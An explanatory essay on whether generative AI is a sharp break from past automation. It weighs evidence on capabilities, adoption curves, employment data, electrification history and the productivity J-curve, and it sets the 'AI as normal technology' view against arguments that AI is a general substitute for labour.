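# Is generative AI a sharp break or a continuation of long-run automation?

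## What would count as a break in the trend

Generative artificial intelligence models are computer models that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. Developers train them on very large collections of existing material, and users direct them with ordinary written or spoken instructions. The technology reached a mass public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and has since spread through offices, schools, newsrooms and social media.

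People disagree about whether generative AI is a sharp break or the latest stage of a process that runs through mechanisation, electricity, computers and the internet. Those who see a break argue that machines have begun to do work that once depended on education and judgement, so the experience of earlier inventions is a poor guide. The worry about jobs, at least, is old. In 1962 the US Congress passed a law to help workers displaced by automation, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026). Both sides can cite accurate figures, partly because "break" covers several claims that need different evidence.

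### Tasks, automation and exposure

Economists usually divide a job into tasks, such as reading a scan in radiology. A machine automates a task when it does the task in place of a worker, and augments the worker when it helps them do the task better. The difference depends on how much correction the output needs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), people with relevant job experience used a scale from 1 to 9 to grade the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. A grade of 7 or more meant that a manager could accept the output without edits, which the paper counted as potential automation. Grades of 4 to 6 meant that the output was useful but a person still had to revise it, which is augmentation.

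Exposure scores estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) warn that these scores measure technical feasibility and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. Better-paid occupations tend to score higher, and the reviewers consider it unclear whether a high score is good or bad for an occupation's workers.

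### Three meanings of a sharp transition

Writers on AI often borrow the term "phase transition", or "phase change", from physics, where it means a substance changing from one state to another. Water on a stove warms steadily until it reaches its boiling point, where it turns to steam and its density drops abruptly, even though the stove's heat is constant. A heated iron magnet, by contrast, loses its magnetism continuously, reaching zero at a critical temperature. In both cases, one quantity changes smoothly past a critical value, and the interactions of a huge number of particles produce a different state.

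Applied to AI, "a break in the trend" can mean a lasting change in the level or slope of a measured series, such as employment, that its earlier course does not predict. This statistical claim leaves open what caused the change and whether it could reverse.

A break can also mean a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change reinforces itself and the system moves to a different stable state. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) produced one under controlled conditions in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*. They let online groups settle on an arbitrary convention, then added committed minorities of different sizes who kept pushing an alternative. Groups switched to the new convention only when the minority exceeded about a quarter of the group.

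A gradual change can cause a sudden one. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Tipping Points*, distinguish a direct tip, in which gradual change in a variable leads to a jump in that same variable, from a contextual tip, in which gradual change in one variable leads to a jump in another. Their example of a contextual tip is a country where human rights slowly worsen, creating the potential for an uprising. Similarly, steady improvement in AI models could cause a sudden change in hiring.

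A third claim concerns the kind of work machines can do. Drawing on the economic literature, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) contrasts generative AI with earlier automation, which mostly took over routine manual and rule-based work. Programmers had to give conventional computers explicit rules. Generative models work from examples instead, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so they can attempt tasks that people find hard to put into rules, such as writing prose or making a medical diagnosis. Such a change may not show up in the statistics for a long time. Industry took decades to build the new kind of factory that electric motors made possible.

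Andrej Karpathy, a software developer formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, mixed these meanings in a well-known remark. In October 2025 he said of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on their own, that "they just don't work". In November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it. He concluded that the models had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" and set off a phase change in software engineering, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. His working habits certainly changed sharply. But he would have made the same switch if agents had improved steadily until they became worth using, so the episode is weak evidence of a jump in the models and even weaker evidence about the whole profession.

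### Four series that can break separately

Anyone who claims a break also has to say what broke. At least four things are in dispute: what models can do, how many people use them, employment, and the quality of information in circulation. Each affects the others, often after a delay, and any one of them can depart from its trend while the others continue on theirs.

There is reasonable evidence of a break in capability on some measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three measures, weighted towards programming and mathematics, accelerated relative to a single straight line through the data from 2023 onward. A pair of lines described these three best, with a jump in level and a slope two to three times steeper for "reasoning" models, which work through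 intermediate steps before they answer. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts. Several other curves did about as well as the pair of lines on the three measures that accelerated, so the researchers could not settle on a precise growth rate.

The date of any break is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 in the group's composite index of test scores, but to October 2024 in a second series that tracks the length of tasks models can complete.

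Progress on ordinary office work looks smoother. Mertens and colleagues contrast "crashing waves", in which models go quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, with "rising tides", in which they improve on short and long tasks together. Their results fit the second pattern. When a task took a person ten times as long, the chance of acceptable output was only about 6.6 percentage points lower, and newer models improved by similar amounts on tasks of all lengths. Progress was still fast. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

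Use is a separate matter, since a free and convenient chat window can multiply the users of a model without improving it at all. Nor does wide use imply heavy use. Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours with generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, according to surveys that Meng and Chen (2026) cite in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*

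Overall employment had shown no comparable jump. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A stable total can still hide a break in one part of the workforce. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports no general loss of jobs but a 19% employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations.

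The quality of information is the hardest of the four to measure. One could count machine-written pages, forged images in circulation, or readers who fail to recognise either, but these counts need not move together. Some of the boldest claims about it come from theory. For example, *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a model in which the number of active human creators falls sharply before the market reaches a new equilibrium.

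### Diffusion and the S-curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users, as distinct from its invention or improvement. It usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. The standard formula is the logistic function:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by time t, t0 is the time when half of them have adopted it, and k sets the speed. The formula follows if f grows at a rate of k × f × (1 − f). New users then appear in proportion both to those who already have the technology and can pass it on, and to those who still lack it.

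Suppose k is 0.3 a year. At the start almost nobody is a user, so the number of users grows by about 35% a year (exp(0.3) ≈ 1.35) and doubles every 2.3 years. Going from 10% to 90% adoption still takes 2 × ln(9) / 0.3 years, or a little under 15.

| Years from midpoint | Share of eventual users | Gain over the next year, in percentage points | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 1.1% | 0.4 | 34% |
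| −10 | 4.7% | 1.6 | 33% |
| −5 | 18.2% | 4.9 | 27% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 7.4 | 15% |
| +5 | 81.8% | 4.1 | 5% |
| +10 | 95.3% | 1.2 | 1% |

The S-shaped adoption curve follows the same rule from beginning to end and has no threshold. Percentage growth slows from the first year. The yearly gain is largest at the midpoint, but the number of users would also have kept growing from a slightly lower level. Someone who lives through the middle ten years might understandably call the change a revolution, because the technology goes from fewer than a fifth of its eventual users to more than four fifths.

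### Why early data cannot settle the matter

In practice, nobody knows the eventual number of users in advance. If L is that ceiling and y is the current number, the growth rule becomes k × y × (1 − y/L). While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the ceiling has almost no effect. Early figures can therefore be used to estimate k fairly well, but they give very little information about L or the midpoint. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct a harsher case, in which growth is purely exponential until y reaches half the ceiling and only then slows. Below that point, curves with different ceilings coincide exactly, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements would not distinguish them.

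Early adoption is also hard to extrapolate from because the first people to take up a technology differ from those who come later. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics with different immunity and incubation periods, each in a population made up of a small group and a large one. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged widely. Similarly, enthusiasm for generative AI among programmers and students may be a poor guide to how hospitals and building firms will adopt it.

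A tipping process can look just like an S-curve in its early visible phase, because growth feeds on itself in both. They differ in ways that a rising curve doesn't show. Take-up below a tipping point would have died out, whereas on an S-curve it would have kept growing from any starting level. After a tip, the new state also persists even if the original push goes away. Centola and colleagues could find their threshold because they ran many groups with minorities of different sizes. There is only one world economy, so the best available substitute is to compare countries, firms or professions that took up the technology to different degrees.

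The same ignorance is a reason to doubt confident predictions that growth is about to level off. Curves fitted to early data tend to place the slowdown close to the present and the ceiling at around twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues cite decades of forecasts that world oil production was about to peak, made while production kept rising. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), some forecasters think no estimate of the ceiling should be trusted before the curve reaches its midpoint.

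### Choosing a baseline and a start date

To call a change a break, we have to say how the series would otherwise have continued. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

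Whether a development counts as a break depends heavily on the trend one assumes. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress, from 1637 to 1876 if the expected growth was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic, which steepens faster than an exponential. Assuming a hyperbola also reduces the jump made by the *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship of the 1850s, from about 400 years to 11 or 13. Sharp breaks do occur. AI Impacts found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, although it had picked trends where it expected to find them.

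The obvious start date for generative AI is November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but other economic changes around that time make it hard to attribute a break in the trend to AI. During the pandemic, hiring collapsed in 2020 and then boomed, and many jobs became remote. A trend that includes those years differs from one that stops in 2019. In March 2022, the US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates steeply. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, lists higher rates, pandemic over-hiring and remote work among the other possible reasons for weak hiring in occupations exposed to AI.

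Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google, show in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022. Vacancies in exposed occupations had also fallen more steeply than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because its oldest members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The other age groups stay the same size.

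Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept part of this. Once they control for changes that affect a whole firm, the relative decline for exposed young workers becomes noticeable only in 2024, and they attribute at least some of the earlier fall to causes other than AI. They doubt that interest rates explain the rest, because the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates. However, their data on rate sensitivity are coarse and do not separate workers by age. The later date makes AI a more plausible cause, since firms had more time to adopt it, but it also means that measuring the decline from November 2022 overstates AI's effect.

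The baseline matters just as much for those who deny a break. The mix of occupations in the United States has been changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the acceleration began before AI was common at work, according to the Yale Budget Lab analysis covered in Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). That counts against AI as the original cause, but it does not rule out a later effect too small for the data to detect. Meng and Chen calculated how large that effect could be. Workers report saving roughly 0.36 hours for every hour they spend with generative AI. If employers had converted all of that saving into lower employment, the response per unit of AI time would be about 0.36. Meng and Chen's re-estimate of the Budget Lab comparison allows values up to 0.39, and the limit stays between 0.37 and 0.39 when they remove an earlier trend starting in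 2015, 2016 or 2017. Under the calculation's assumptions, which include that all occupations respond alike, a finding of no clear decline is compatible both with no job losses and with the loss of as much work as the technology has saved.

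## The case that generative AI continues an old pattern

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of the continuity view. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread the way earlier technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term allows for large effects. A better model has to pass through several slow stages before it changes how people work, and they expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

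Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak product nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called it strange that many readers warmed to their essay after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointing.

### Four stages and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. The table follows Narayanan's conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, with some detail from the essay.

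| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks, or standard tests | Researchers crowding around popular ideas; hardware and cost |
| Innovation in products | A code editor with built-in AI | Trials with professionals doing realistic work | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to learn new habits and avoid the risks |
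| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The argument depends least on invention. Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. They do suspect that AI research is prone to herding, since the field sidelined neural networks for decades before they became dominant.

The gap between capability and reliability slows the process of turning a method into a product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. This took them more than two decades because they could not safely expand each round of learning as fast as in a simulated game. Test scores don't measure this gap between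 capability and reliability. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

A company can release a product to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to find a use for it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide.

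Adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals tried a newer tool from the software company Epic that was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could draw on a diagnosis someone had already made.

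Adaptation can stall for generations. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

This evidence is strongest for medicine, transport and criminal justice. It applies less to work where errors do little harm and a user can check the result at once. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, had already lost substantial numbers of jobs when they wrote. They therefore allow for fast change in some trades but predict that it will not reach most of the economy at the same time.

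### How electricity reached the factory

The main historical precedent is electrification. According to the History News Network, light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, reports that only about 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899. Factories were also slow to adopt electricity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) shows that a factory probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, but steam engines still provided around 80% of the capacity for driving machines at the turn of the century.

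Steam power had determined the layout of the factory. A single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

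At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, a motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old system of belts and pulleys. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Engineers then tried "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Factories could do without the shafts only with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor.

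That let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings with lighter walls that no longer had to support heavy overhead equipment. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the long delay to two causes. It did not pay to scrap factories that still worked, and cheap power from regional utilities became widely available only after about 1914. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, as an investment boom gave firms the chance to build new plants.

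The delay supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the growth that followed complicates their case. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright call this a "remarkable discontinuity". A forecast that extended the pre-war trend would have missed it completely. Electricity spread gradually but still produced a break in the trend, because the largest gains came only with the new factories.

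The surge had causes besides electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and trying to keep their workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these changes and the new factory system.

British industry started electrifying later than American industry but moved faster, matching the American level by the end of the 1930s, because latecomers could copy a system whose problems the pioneers had already fixed. The forty-year wait was therefore not inherent to electricity, which is why David and Wright warned against using the electric motor's history to predict the course of computers. The same caution applies to generative AI. Most offices already have the computers and connections it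 needs, which removes one cause of delay, but they still have to redesign the work.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may be a measurement error. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to develop new processes and train people before they benefit from it, and national accounts measure these investments poorly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this distorts measured productivity. While firms build this intangible capital, statisticians count the labour used but miss much of the capital it produces, so they underestimate productivity growth. Later the capital raises ordinary output, but the accounts still omit it from the inputs, so they overestimate growth. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

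Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day. If it assigns ten of them to redesign its process for a year, output falls to 90 units and measured productivity drops by 10%, although the redesign is also valuable. The next year, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units a day. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2 units per worker, but it is only a fifth higher than at the start, and some of that gain is the return on the year of redesign.

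The effect can last a long time. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated in a 2018 working paper that the level of US productivity, adjusted for intangible investment, including that tied to software and computer hardware, was 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap was still widening decades after firms began to buy computers. The effect of AI investment was "small but growing" at the time of the paper.

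Sources disagree about where generative AI stands on such a curve. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the claim that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase". *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* suggests instead that we may still be on the way down, with firms diverting resources into adoption while slow steps in their workflows hold back the gains.

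The J-curve explains why weak productivity figures do not prove that AI has failed, but it cannot show that AI will succeed, because firms that invest heavily in a useless technology will also record a dip. As David (2000) pointed out in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, some of the paths that firms explore during such a transition lead nowhere, and nothing guarantees a recovery. One strong year is also poor evidence that the gains have arrived, since productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons. If AI did cause the acceleration of 2025, large gains arrived within about three years of ChatGPT's release, which would fit the J-curve but count against the expectation that such gains take decades.

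### A long record of alarms

People who expect continuity often point out that earlier generations also feared machines would make them redundant. In 1589 the English clergyman William Lee invented a machine for knitting stockings. According to a traditional story, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because she feared it would turn hand-knitters into beggars. Machine knitting grew into a large industry, although two centuries later its workers smashed knitting frames in the Luddite protests over falling pay.

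John Maynard Keynes is an odd member of the list because his forecast was hopeful. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he warned of "technological unemployment" but considered it temporary. He thought that a century of growth would let people work about 15 hours a week, which looks badly wrong.

In 1964, amid fears that computers would cause mass unemployment, the US Congress set up a commission on technology, automation and economic progress. Its 1966 report rejected those fears, concluding that technology eliminates jobs but not work. By then, US unemployment had fallen below 4%.

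Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was far too optimistic about the machines, but he was right not to expect them to cause mass unemployment.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. This was an estimate of exposure, and the paper did not predict how many jobs would disappear, though news reports often treated the figure as a forecast of job losses. More Americans had jobs in 2023 than in 2013.

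These five cases are a monarch's worry, a hopeful essay, an official inquiry that dismissed the alarm, a forecast about technology and an estimate of what machines could do, so they do not amount to five failed predictions of mass unemployment.

### What happened to the radiologists

The most instructive forecast came in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years.

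Hinton drew a conclusion about jobs from a prediction about software, and the conclusion was wrong. Narayanan notes that forecasts show radiology growing for decades, and adds that this does not seem to be because anyone has found something radiologists do better than AI. If he is right, the technical prediction has largely come true, though not necessarily on Hinton's schedule. But failing to find a human advantage is weaker evidence than showing that software does better in ordinary hospitals, and Epic's sepsis tool also looked good before doctors used it.

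Narayanan's tentative explanation is that jobs are more than bundles of tasks. Radiologists also advise on which scan a patient needs, discuss unclear findings with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Faster reading can also make scans cheaper and increase demand for them. Hinton's advice was risky even on his own assumptions. An American who entered medical school in 2016 would have qualified as a radiologist around 2025, so a halt to training would have cut the supply of new specialists while hospitals still needed them.

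Radiology is therefore good evidence against predicting job losses from test scores alone, but weaker evidence that radiologists' jobs are permanently safe. Law, liability and patients' trust provide some of their protection, but all three can change, and other occupations have much less of this protection.

### What past false alarms can tell us

Suppose we ignore these differences and count all six cases, including Hinton's, as false alarms of the same kind as today's. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened in n previous trials:

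P = 1 / (n + 2)

After six false alarms, the chance that the next alarm is correct is one in eight. The rule assumes that we knew nothing about the odds beforehand and that all the cases are alike, so the exact figure means little. But even if we grant both assumptions, six false alarms are not enough to dismiss a seventh alarm.

The list is also a biased sample, because people compiled it to illustrate failure. It rarely includes handloom weavers or telephone operators, who had good reason to fear for their trades. The record is reassuring about the total amount of work but mixed for particular occupations. *What 140 years of occupational data show* covers how quickly occupations have grown and shrunk.

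False alarms are mainly a reason to distrust the people who raise them. If someone predicts mass unemployment whenever a new machine appears, their latest prediction tells us almost nothing about the machine, including whether it is safe. To judge whether it is safe, we need to know why the earlier fears did not come true and whether the same reason still applies.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automating a task lowers its cost, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do, including work that did not exist before. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers came to operate and monitor machines. This pattern has a long history, but it depends on people remaining better than machines at something valuable.

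*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) is a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor and some of their strongest opponents, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. Both sides expected that displaced workers could probably switch to other tasks until "strong AGI" arrives. They defined this as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, while being faster and cheaper. By definition, such systems would also be better than people at switching to new tasks. Past automation is a good guide to the labour market as long as people keep an advantage in some tasks, but it cannot show how long that will last.

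### How the view has moved

By November 2026 the emphasis of this position had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They describe advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still believe that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability does.

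Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks in its way. They say many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously and neglect the bottlenecks. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

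In medicine, Kapoor and colleagues agree with sceptics that clinical trials will still take years, though AI may well speed up drug discovery. Enthusiasts, by contrast, predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Kapoor and colleagues also ask how to ease this bottleneck, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations or rethinking how regulators work. Slow trials limit what AI can deliver until someone redesigns them, much as line shafts limited the gains from electricity until factories were redesigned.

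The clearest change in Narayanan and Kapoor's work is the attention they give to AI that automates AI research. In their 2025 guide, they said that they had barely discussed it because better technical design could not overcome bottlenecks outside the system. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved such self-improvement. Measuring progress towards it comes first on their 2026 research agenda. They still doubt that it is close, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

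The core claim has survived these changes. The first essay already compared AI to electricity, so calling AI "transformative" is less of a reversal than it may sound. But the later writing gives less space to why change will be slow and more to which obstacles society should remove. If those reforms succeed, AI will spread faster than the historical pattern suggests.

### Does "normal" rule anything out?

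Critics complain that the word "normal" can cover almost any future. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives handing many of their big decisions to AI. The post objects that a world in which software makes most of the decisions at Apple would be nothing like the arrival of the internet. *On different worldviews* instead describes the position as closer to a null hypothesis, the default assumption that nothing special is going on, than to a claim of its own.

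Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis will strike many readers as "almost tautological", and they call it a "very weak claim". They argue that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies can be sorted into normal and abnormal ones. They consider this worth stating because many people in the AI industry believe the opposite. They admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they thought it would not make the contrast clear.

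This reply defends the framework but makes it less informative. If both modest growth and the automation of most mental work over several decades count as normal, calling AI normal gives a worker or a government little idea of what to expect. The view does have a limit, though, because its authors agreed in the joint statement that it will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

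The more specific claims about speed should be easier to check than one that takes a decade to test. Narayanan and Kapoor describe organisational change as a bottleneck. That claim would be wrong if productivity growth rose sharply in most industries and stayed high while firms barely changed how they work. Rapid adoption of AI for unsupervised decisions in hospitals or courts would contradict their prediction about high-stakes work. Slow productivity growth would be less informative, since it could mean that firms are still reorganising or that the technology has little more to offer.

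## The case that generative AI breaks the pattern

People who expect a break doubt that workers will always keep an advantage over machines in some valuable kind of work. Their three main arguments are independent and concern how much human work AI could eventually do, what kind of work it can already do, and how quickly it improves and spreads.

### A substitute for labour in general

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that the Industrial Revolution raised wages by making labour the scarce input. When most people farmed, land was scarce. Extra workers could not get much more food out of the same fields, so wages stayed near subsistence. Industry then allowed people to build ever more machines, but the machines needed workers to run them, so the price of labour rose. A machine that could do everything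 a worker does would reverse this, because firms could add labour as easily as they add computers.

Partial automation can have the opposite effect. Suppose an accountant needs ten hours to prepare a company's accounts, and AI takes over nine of them at almost no cost. The accountant can now serve ten clients in the time one used to take, so an hour of their work is worth more if there are enough clients. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026) that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described this effect in May 2026. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time. But if AI later does the tenth hour for $5, few clients will pay a person much more than that. Wages could rise through most of the process and collapse at the end, so good pay early on would not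 refute Korinek.

Korinek and Donghyun Suh worked out when this happens in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can keep rising. If there is a limit to the complexity of tasks humans can do and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, when automation displaces workers faster than investment supplies the equipment that the remaining jobs need.

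The best reply is that no such substitute exists yet. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, points out that no occupation in the US Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, the company's AI model. As long as a job includes an essential task that AI cannot do, the employer still needs a person who can do it.

Economists also appeal to comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, computing capacity would be limited, so firms would use it where it was worth most and hire people for the rest. This is a good argument that people would still find work, but not that they would earn a decent wage. Unless customers specifically want a person, an employer will not pay someone more than the computing capacity to do the same job would cost, so the most a worker could earn in that job would fall if that cost kept falling.

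Korinek's argument therefore holds despite the reply, but only as a conditional claim. It describes what would follow if there were a general substitute for labour and gives no date for one, so today's employment figures can neither confirm nor refute it.

### Work without written rules

The second argument concerns tasks that AI can already do. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and assist them in tasks that call for judgement or persuasion. People often cannot explain how they do tasks that call for judgement or persuasion. Autor later named this obstacle to automation Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell".

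Learned models don't need programmers to spell out the rules for a task. During training, developers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers so that its output comes closer to the examples. The finished model contains a procedure that nobody wrote down and nobody can fully read. In 2004, Levy and Murnane chose a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to reduce to rules. In 2010, Google announced that its experimental cars were driving themselves on public roads.

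Under rule-based automation, a clerk who lost work to a database could, at least in principle, train for a job built on writing, diagnosis or advice. Generative AI attempts those tasks too, so retraining for them may lead workers into jobs that are also exposed to automation.

Defenders of continuity can reply that learning from examples is much older than ChatGPT. Banks were already using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, and email providers have long trained spam filters on messages that users reported. If the break was machines learning without rules, it happened decades ago, and employment adjusted slowly. This is a good objection to dating the break to ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is a weaker objection to the broader claim that generative AI breaks the pattern, because a single language model can attempt thousands of tasks, while a cheque reader did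 only one.

A more practical reply is that unwritten rules are hard to inspect, so someone still has to check the results. Suppose a report takes an hour to write. AI drafts it for free, but a person needs 20 minutes to check each draft and has to rewrite one in five. The average report then takes 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes, a saving of nearly half. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62, and the firm would do better without AI. The saving therefore depends on both how easily people can recognise a good draft and how often the model produces one.

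Learned models have extended automation to a new kind of work. But firms can use them profitably for some tasks and not others, which makes a simultaneous break across all office work less likely.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI can write software, including the software used to develop and install AI, whereas electric motors could not design better motors or rebuild the factories around them. If this ability shortens the delays between invention and use, the decades that electricity needed may be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

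In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) places generative AI at the start of a fourth phase of digitalisation. The earlier phases converted paper records into data, then automated business processes, then connected whole industries through platforms and cloud computing. In the fourth phase, AI agents plan, write, test and revise the digital systems themselves. Schieferdecker calls this recursion a qualitative break, although she acknowledges that programmers have long generated some code automatically and that it is still unclear how far the new phase will reach.

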